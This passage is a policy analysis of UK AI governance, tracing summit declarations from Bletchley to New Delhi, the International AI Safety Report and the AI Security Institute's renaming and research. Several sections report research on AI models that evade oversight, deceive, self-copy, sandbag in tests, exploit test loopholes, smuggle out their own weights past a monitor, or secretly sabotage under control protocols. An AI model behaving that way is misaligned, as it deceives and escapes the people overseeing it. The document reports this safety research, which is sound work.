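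This is a strong argument for assigning some people to study those dangers, but it does less to justify the treatment of present harms, because the white paper's principles were voluntary and neither the summit nor the Taskforce's new name strengthened them.

The Government Office for Science doubted that work on present harms had to compete with work on future risks. It expected many future risks to be more severe versions of today's, so addressing present harms would be "good preparation" for some of them. It thought that concentrating on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear, near-term ones would be "inefficient". It wrote in the discussion paper that even discrimination could be "a kind of alignment problem", since a biased model is doing something its developers did not intend.

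## What the summit declarations said, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Four AI summits produced agreed texts between November 2023 and February 2026, and the UK endorsed the main text at every one except Paris. British officials could describe the dangers of frontier AI as they liked in their own papers, but to include those dangers in an international declaration they needed wording that other governments would accept.

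| Text | Who agreed | Aims in the title | Dangers named | Action promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Safety, through the name of the summit | Misuse, problems of control, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Research on frontier safety, national policies based on risk, a meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safe, innovative, inclusive | A "broad range of risks", with none singled out | Support for AI safety institutes |
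| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Help with chemical or biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety | "Severe risks", left to each company to specify | Published safety frameworks with thresholds |
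| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the UK or the US | Inclusive, sustainable | Digital divides, market concentration, risks to information integrity | A platform for public interest AI, research on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by the later count, including the UK and the US | "Impact", through the name of the summit | None | Voluntary platforms, guides and networks |

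### Three senses of "safety" at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was the first agreed text. It uses "safe" and "safety" in three senses within four paragraphs.

The Bletchley Declaration begins by affirming that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Here a system is safe because it serves people and deserves their confidence, which is close to what British ministers had meant in 2018 and 2021. Two paragraphs later, safety appears in a long list of issues, separately from fairness, ethics, bias and privacy. The next paragraph is about "particular safety risks" at the frontier, and there safety means protection from what the most capable models might do.

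The signatories attributed those risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought frontier systems might also amplify disinformation. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although the Government Office for Science had discussed human extinction in a paper the week before.

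Joining these aims let governments that wanted different things sign the same declaration. The European Union, which was preparing an AI Act that sorted systems by risk, could point to a line about "classifications and categorisations of risk". British ministers could point to the phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate", and poorer countries to a passage on building their own AI capacity and closing the "development gap". The phrases clearly match these governments' aims, but the final text does not show who asked for which one.

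China and the United States could both accept the paragraph on catastrophic harm because it left each free to decide how to respond to the risk. The signatories twice wrote that policies could depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They did not say what should happen when their aims conflict, for instance when testing a model properly would delay a product that a government wants on the market.

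The signatories gave somewhat more weight to frontier risks, though. They called work on these risks "especially urgent", and the declaration's only agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop national policies on them. They called bias, privacy and the other items on the long list "critically important" but mostly left them to existing international bodies. They also said that companies developing frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The British government therefore got its subject into the part of the text that led to further work, but had to affirm many other aims as well.

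The UK Government's publicity for the Bletchley Declaration focused on frontier AI and left out most of the declaration's other content. On the day of the agreement, the UK Government (2023) told the press that countries had reached a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks "posed by frontier AI", although the declaration's passages on opportunity are about AI in general. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also stressed "collaborative action on frontier AI safety".

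Later readers also quoted the declaration accurately but used only the half they needed. When Saqib Bhatti told the Commons in May 2024 what countries had agreed at Bletchley, he quoted the four adjectives from the opening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) quoted the frontier paragraph to explain its focus on risks from the most capable systems.

### Seoul puts innovation and inclusion beside safety

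Six months later South Korea and the UK held a second summit, where leaders agreed one text and ministers agreed another the next day. In the leaders' text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and gave them equal prominence. All three had come up at Bletchley, but only safety was in that summit's name and only frontier safety had an agenda.

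The leaders wrote about languages, gender diversity, the environment and the UN's development goals, but named no specific danger. They also backed the new AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up. An annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), calls safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". That makes safety a means to innovation, an idea British ministers had held since 2018.

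The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the following day at the AI Seoul Summit, was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration had been. It has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of "severe risk". A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

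The corresponding phrase at Bletchley had been "issues of control", which gave testers little to look for. A laboratory can test for self-copying, and the non-profit ARC Evals had been doing so in 2023. Ministers wrote of both a model's ability to evade oversight and its "propensity" to do so, a distinction British officials had drawn in their October 2023 discussion paper.

The statement still uses "safety" in more than one sense. In the section on inclusivity, ministers praised AI's potential for "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents". Here safety means using AI to protect against other dangers, as it did in the 2018 British plans for robots in mines and reactors.

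China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, and Mexico and New Zealand are new to it. China may have objected to the more detailed wording on severe risk, but no published explanation confirms or rules this out.

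The ministers' boldest promise was to identify thresholds, meaning levels of danger above which a model would pose a severe risk unless somebody reduced it. They planned to do this with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put this more strongly, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The text that other governments signed in Paris nine months later does not mention thresholds.

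### What the companies promised about thresholds

Companies promised more than governments did in Seoul. Sixteen of them agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archive copy in AGORA). The sixteen included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai also agreed, although its government did not join the ministerial statement.

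Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company had chosen them. The company would assess its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would monitor how close a model was to a threshold and describe in advance what it would do if the model reached it. If safeguards could not bring the risk below the threshold, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

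Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Before release, its testers compare what beginners can plan with and without the model. If the model makes a large difference, the company might train it to refuse such requests, add filters and protect the model's files from theft, then test again. The promise not to release the model applies only if the danger is still above the threshold.

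This is the closest any of the summit texts comes to a rule that could stop a product. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Firms were to take "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody had a veto, so even a reckless company could keep the promise. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the change publicly, and they could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or dangerous to reveal. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

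More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK Government's page on the commitments (2024). When a parliamentarian asked how ministers would make companies keep their commitments, Feryal Clark replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". The AI Security Institute had no power to compel developers, but Clark said it was in discussion with all the major ones about putting their frameworks into practice.

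There is some evidence that the frameworks affected decisions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had agreed to roughly this procedure in Seoul, though some already had similar policies and might have done the same without the summit.

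Bengio and colleagues also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A company might therefore miss a dangerous ability altogether, which would undermine the scheme because it relies on tests to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why the UK did not sign in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI (AI Action Summit, 2025). The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This list keeps every adjective from the opening of the Bletchley Declaration except "responsible", and adds several more. Their priorities were competition, jobs, the environment, international coordination and wider access to AI. They also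 announced a platform to support AI in the public interest, and recorded that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time.

The Paris statement does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic". It says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and it commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation. For future work on trust and safety, it names information integrity and transparency.

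Neither the UK nor the United States signed the declaration. A spokesman for the prime minister said it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*). The government felt the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

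Ministers repeated those two complaints for months in nearly identical words. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made them in the House of Lords on 26 February. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated them in a letter to Lord Effingham on 24 July. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to "fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

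The AI minister gave the most informative account in March, in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). She said the UK had "worked hard" to get wording that balanced opportunity with security, but the negotiators could not agree on every part. She noted that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on the workforce. None of the ministers identified a sentence the UK wanted to remove or supplied one it wanted to add.

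The US government gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off", and BusinessCloud reported that he put pro-growth policies ahead of safety. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", because the British found the text too vague while the Americans were wary of regulation in general.

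Many people suspected that the UK was simply following the United States. The prime minister's spokesman denied it, saying "This isn’t about the US. This is about our own national interest". Clark's account gives the denial some support, because negotiators arguing over the balance of the text must have had objections before Vance spoke. But they could still have known what the Americans intended, or ministers could have found it easier to refuse alongside the US.

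Critics took issue with the government's reasons for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact titled its response *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford regarded the summit as a missed opportunity for global governance, but they welcomed the declaration's move away from the earlier concentration on safety, which the British government had presented as a gap.

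The government's complaint is fair as a description of the text. The statement does not mention national security, and on governance the signatories called for "a global reflection". Birtwistle also has a point, because the text was non-binding and the government said it agreed with "much" of it, which makes an omission a weak reason to reject it. Ministers had signed the equally general Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, although that was under Rishi Sunak and a second, more specific document accompanied it. Keir Starmer's ministers chose to judge the Paris statement on security, and three days after the summit closed they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

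### The UK's signature in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, a year later, was the first in the series hosted by a country in the Global South and drew about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The UK endorsed the declaration. The text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists the UK as a supporter, with no reservation beside its name, along with the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. News reports on the day gave slightly fewer supporters. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the Indian government information service Vikaspedia, later gave 91, presumably because more had joined.

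The declaration committed its supporters to very little. It has seven themes, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. For most of them, the supporters "take note of" an initiative and describe it as voluntary, non-binding or both. This is weak diplomatic language, since a government can take note of something without supporting it. The Daily Sabah report *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments.

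The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. The closest passage is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the supporters called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to social and economic benefits. They thought it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better, and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The text has no equivalent to the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI.

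In *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a press release of 16 February, the UK government said its ministers would promote growth, jobs and better public services in India. It announced support for AI in 40 African languages and for a computing hub in Cape Town, as part of a £58 million development programme that the UK had launched with partners at Bletchley. Apart from the name of the Bletchley summit, the press release mentions safety once, in a quotation from David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, about "baking in robust and fair safety standards that protect us all".

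The UK's signature in New Delhi makes its refusal to sign in Paris harder to explain. The government's complaint that the Paris declaration was unclear about global governance is reasonably consistent with signing in New Delhi. The Paris declaration made loose promises about governance, including a commitment to align the various international efforts, while the New Delhi text barely deals with the subject and so contains less that could be unclear. The government's other complaint, about national security, is harder to reconcile with signing, because the New Delhi passage on security is about the security of AI systems. It addresses the challenge that AI poses to national security no better than the Paris declaration did.

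The United States also refused to sign in 2025 and signed in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings suggested that Washington could nonetheless sign because the declaration was voluntary and created no new international body. Those terms would also have made it easy for the UK to sign. The two countries' matching choices at both summits might suggest that their decisions were linked, but both may simply have been willing to sign a text that required almost nothing of them.

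techUK, in *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026), described the path since Bletchley as one "from existential risk to strategic deployment, from safety to competitive advantage". That is accurate for the declarations, though it skips over Seoul, where ministers were more exact about severe risks than at any other summit. It is the wrong way round for the scientific report that Bletchley set in motion.

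### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley signatories resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. A week after the summit, a ministerial statement to Parliament listed a more definite result, a "State of the Science" report on "the capabilities and risks posed by frontier AI". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, would lead it.

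An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Ninety-six experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute served as the secretariat and did much of the organisational work, but the writers had full control of the content. They made no policy recommendations.

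The International AI Safety Report defined its subject as "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and looked at the most advanced systems of the time and what might follow. Officials had used a similar definition of frontier AI for Bletchley, also based on capability. The 2025 edition covered a very wide range of harms from general-purpose AI.

| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
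|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same, with criminal use of AI-generated content |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, bias, loss of control | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

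"AI safety" in the title of the 2025 edition covered biased recruitment tools and copyright disputes as well as biological weapons. That scope matched the Bletchley Declaration as a whole, not only its paragraph on frontier AI.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the second edition to "emerging risks", which they defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They acknowledged in a footnote that this made the report narrower than the first edition, which had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They chose the narrower scope because knowledge of frontier risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review more valuable there, and because a new UN scientific panel on AI was going to assess the wider effects.

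This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel does its part, but the definition is less strict than it looks. It still covers effects on jobs, which come from the spread of ordinary systems as much as from the most advanced ones. It no longer covers privacy, although a more capable model may well be better at working out personal facts from scraps of data. The choice of subjects seems to depend on what other bodies were covering at least as much as on whether a risk comes from the most advanced systems.

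By February 2026, governments' declarations had kept the Bletchley Declaration's hopeful adjectives and promises of inclusion, while its concern with the risks of frontier AI had moved to the scientists' report. Both the report and a new declaration were presented at New Delhi, but governments endorsed only the declaration. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

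The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes such reports hard for governments to use. Officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The timetable makes this worse. The experts finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that were significantly better than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

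American involvement is less clear than it was. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition names about 30 countries and organisations that nominated panel members. The United States is not among them, but the list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete.

The UK remained the report's secretariat, and in March 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that the report was "an important foundation for international collaboration" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But British ministers' vocabulary had changed between the two editions. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote in a joint foreword with his French counterpart that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In the 2026 edition, India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities", while Kanishka Narayan,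 writing for the UK, looked forward to AI that delivers "security, opportunity and growth". The word "safety" occurs in Narayan's foreword only in the report's name and his own job title.

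## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which ran the secretariat for both editions of the scientific report, became the AI Security Institute between them. Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He also said that the institute's work would not change, which can be checked against its founding paper and its research since.

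### The first mandate

Sunak's ministers set out the Institute's purpose in a Command Paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. By that standard, it would have done its job if officials learned of a dangerous ability before anyone used it, whatever ministers then did about it. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that caught the United States unprepared in 1957.

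The Institute had three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on how to make AI safer, and passing information between governments, companies, universities and the public. DSIT expected the first tests to cover four subjects:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve good and harmful ends alike, such as knowledge of biology or skill at finding flaws in software.
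- Societal impacts, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm, manipulation and damage to democracy.
- The safety and security of the system itself, such as whether users can get round its safeguards or thieves can steal the model.
- Loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

DSIT kept the broad definition of "AI safety" from the Bletchley summit and defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack. Under these definitions, a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon is a safety problem, while the theft of the underlying model is a security problem. The Institute's scope included both. But ministers in 2025 mostly used "security" for problems that would have counted as "safety" in 2023.

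The Institute had no power to compel anyone. DSIT wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. It depended on companies to extend the early access they had promised the Taskforce. Like Hogarth, DSIT did not want companies to be the only ones checking their own models, and it added that national security tests required secret knowledge that only governments had.

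The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building British capability, stayed with the department's policy staff, so the Institute could concentrate on risk. Like the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Institute was not established by an Act of Parliament, so ministers could rename it in a speech. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as part of DSIT, which ministers had abolished that July.

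### Labour's promise and the plan for growth

During the election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. That promise had become looser by the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The government did not name an AI bill.

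The planned law was also supposed to give the Institute a legal basis of its own. In *Our First Year*, in November 2024, its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" to make AI safer over the long term. The Institute had by then tested 16 models without a legal right to access any of them.

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written at its request. Most of Clifford's 50 recommendations were about computing power, data, skills and getting businesses and public services to use AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world", new jobs and a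 smaller, more efficient state.

In the same speech, Kyle presented security as a condition of growth, because "businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them". Ministers had been saying this since 2018, but with different threats in mind. Kyle was talking about state-sponsored hackers and fraudsters who had used a fake video call to steal $25 million.

A bill that put duties on the leading AI companies fitted poorly with the growth plan, because ministers wanted the same companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services. The press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its assistant, Claude, could improve those services. The agreement was not improper, and a separate unit in the department had negotiated it, but it gave the government another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models the Institute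 tests.

### What ministers added, kept and left out

Three texts make up the second mandate: the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*; Kyle's speech that day; and his written statement to Parliament ten days later.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Understand the most serious risks, so that policymakers can keep the country safe |
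| Who needs protection | "The UK and humanity" | British citizens, those of allied countries, democratic institutions |
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation, persuasion | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Loss of control | One of four subjects for testing | In the speech and the statement to Parliament, but not in the press release |
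| Effects on society | Bias, privacy, psychological harm, democracy | Bias and free speech outside the Institute's focus, the rest unmentioned |
| Main partners | Companies, universities, charities, other governments, security agencies | Home Office, defence scientists, cybersecurity agencies, companies, allies |
| Legal powers | None | None |

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The first example of such misuse was using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to outlaw owning AI tools optimised for this purpose, and the new team would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess what frontier models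 could do in fields such as chemistry and biology.

Kyle's speech indicates that the Institute was still working on loss of control. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) also said that risks might come "from the models themselves". Someone who read only the press release might have concluded that this work had stopped, because the examples ministers gave of the Institute's focus were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, which all involve a person who intends harm. The speech and the statement are better evidence of the mandate because in them the responsible minister explained it at some length.

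The intended audience for the results also changed. In 2023 DSIT said that the Institute would "make its work available to the world", though it expected to withhold sensitive findings. In Munich, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a new model, Kyle told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said it could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. The Institute has been more open than he suggested. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

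### Bias and free speech

Ministers described the Institute's role on bias in three slightly different ways. In the press release, they said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle said its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", and that they were scientists rather than politicians. In the statement to Parliament, he said their work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. The first could describe a change of policy, but the other two imply that nothing had changed.

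The part about free speech ruled out work that nobody had assigned to the Institute. Freedom of speech does not appear in its founding paper, where the nearest subjects are disinformation and damage to democracy. Bias does appear several times, including as an example of the societal impacts that the Institute would test for. DSIT also suggested that researchers might develop ways to find bias in the data that companies use to train models.

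The Institute had also done its own research on bias. In February 2024, it described a test of career advice (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and hobbies, then had a language model act as each teenager's friend and suggest a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had well-off parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less well-off parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

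This test is a good answer to Kyle's argument that judgements about bias are for politicians. The researchers measured how much the advice changed and noted that the recommended careers paid differently, which is ordinary scientific work. Whether a particular difference in treatment is unjust can be a political question, but the researchers could have left ministers to decide what to do about the result, as they do when a model turns out to be good at hacking.

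Kyle (2025) gave a better argument in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that funded ways to tackle discrimination. A small team can reasonably leave a subject to others, but neither programme gave anyone the Institute's access to unreleased models, and companies could choose whether to buy assurance. No public body had the job of checking, before a new frontier model's release, whether it gave worse advice to poorer teenagers.

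### Whether the work changed

Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change" and that the new name reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on". The Institute's published research supports much of both claims, although the first was odd in a press release that announced a new team.

| Work | Before the renaming | After it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests of separate skills, partly with outside experts | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025, then simulated attacks on whole networks | Grew |
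| Biology and chemistry | Question sets and expert testing | Continued, with few details published | Stayed |
| Loss of control | Demonstrations, tests of AI agents, first safety arguments | Separate research on autonomy, control and alignment | Grew |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get round them | Stronger attacks, joint work with companies to fix weaknesses | Grew |
| Persuasion and emotional influence | An early study of whether people want humanlike AI | Large experiments on persuasion, studies of flattery and political information | Grew |
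| Effects across society | Assessments of "impacts on society", a call for outside research | A new programme on "societal resilience" | Grew |
| Crime | Covered partly through cyber work | A dedicated team | New |
| Bias and discrimination | A case study in February 2024 | Not a listed research area | Stopped |

The Institute increased its work on loss of control almost at once. A month after the renaming, it published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which gave misuse and loss of control as the two main examples of the risks the Institute was working on. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*, which describes three kinds of research on loss of control.

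Researchers on autonomous systems ask whether a model could escape human oversight. They built 50 tasks to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out its own files while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another AI system. The researchers also worried about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly in a test so people underestimate it. A model might do this only when it detects a test, or wait to misbehave until a date after testing should have ended.

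The control team assumes that a model may have the wrong aims, and looks for ways to stop it from doing damage. For example, a second AI system might monitor the model's work, or the developer might restrict what the model can access. To test these precautions, the team built computer systems like those AI companies use, gave a model an ordinary task and an act of sabotage to carry out secretly, and checked whether the monitoring caught the sabotage.

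Alignment researchers work on the harder problem of making models that would not try such things. The Institute first looked for guarantees that very capable systems will be honest. In one method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that lies are easier to expose than to defend. But a dishonest system may be able to make a false argument so complicated that an honest one could not find the flaw in any practical amount of time. The Institute's researchers hoped to solve this problem with mathematics, then check the solution on real models.

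This research doesn't fit the everyday meaning of "security" very well, since it need not involve a hostile person, but the Institute expanded it under the new name. In February 2026 the Institute announced that the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with partners, was supporting its first 60 research projects.

Much of the Institute's work on how AI affects people and society had continued under different names by 2026, which is more surprising because Kyle's remarks about bias might suggest that the Institute was giving it up. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in his *third progress report* that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead this work, and Summerfield was still a research director in 2026.

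"Human influence" now covers manipulation and emotional dependence. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender by questioning them, and that player may be lying. The game tests how well an AI system can deceive people and read their intentions. In December 2025 the journal Science published the Institute's large study of how chatbots persuade people. The Institute has also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

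"Societal resilience" covers problems that might appear once AI is used everywhere, such as people relying on it too much, markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact, and changes to the labour market. The Institute called this "a new research activity for 2025". It overlaps with the older work on societal impacts but added subjects, including jobs, that the founding paper had not listed for testing. In February 2026 the Institute published a pilot study of how much AI models increase productivity in common office tasks.

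In 2024 the Institute asked whether a model gave unequal career advice to teenagers of different backgrounds. Its 2025 agenda covered career advice again, alongside health and relationships, but the Institute now planned to study whether the advice was good or bad for the people who received it. A model could do well in the second kind of study and still steer poorer teenagers towards lower-paid work.

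The Institute had moved away from bias well before Kyle's speech. In February 2024 it was planning to focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts" (effects on people's minds and beliefs). None of the titles or summaries on the AI Security Institute's blog since then mentions bias. Around the time of the renaming, a summary of the AI Safety Institute's research listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The announcement therefore ended work that had apparently been inactive for a year. It also made the work hard to restart, since staff would have to go against a minister's public statement.

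The new criminal misuse team has published less than the older teams. It began by collecting requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing. It put many versions of each request to a range of models and had another AI system grade whether the answers gave substantial help. The team acknowledged that these first tests used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would help rather than whether its help would work. In December 2025 and early 2026 it published posts about child sexual abuse material and a method for testing assistance with fraud.

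The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest summary of the tests. By then AI models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The Institute's *Frontier AI trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence as the main areas. That list would have fitted the 2023 mandate, except that it leaves out bias and privacy. The models kept improving, and by spring 2026 two had completed one of the Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

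This evidence has two weaknesses. The Institute grew from about two dozen researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by 2026, so nearly every subject could grow even if its share of the effort fell. The Institute also keeps some work secret, and left the details of its biology and chemistry research out of the 2025 agenda. Even so, Kyle was largely right that the existing work would continue, but he was wrong that the Institute's staff had always had the priorities he described, because bias was one of their original subjects and they had published research on it.

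### Defence ties, political cover and the international network

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the partnership with defence scientists. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the British government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI companies had recently announced plans to bring their models into such work. AI Now argued that using frontier models in this way was itself a danger to national security, because they have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

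The announcement only partly supports this objection. Ministers described the partnership as a way to assess risks and did not mention using the Institute to prepare models for the armed forces. Security agencies had also been involved since 2023, when the director of GCHQ joined the Taskforce's advisory board. But the ties became closer. By 2026 the Institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the Cabinet Office issued its October 2026 press release on AI risks jointly with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. An organisation this close to the security services may find it harder to criticise their use of AI.

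Defenders of the new name thought it protected the work politically. "AI safety" had become contested, especially in the United States, where some politicians associated it with censorship and excessive regulation, but hardly any politician opposes national security. On this view, Kyle gave up a word and a subject that the Institute had already stopped working on, and in return its scientists could keep studying dangerous models with the continued cooperation of American companies and officials.

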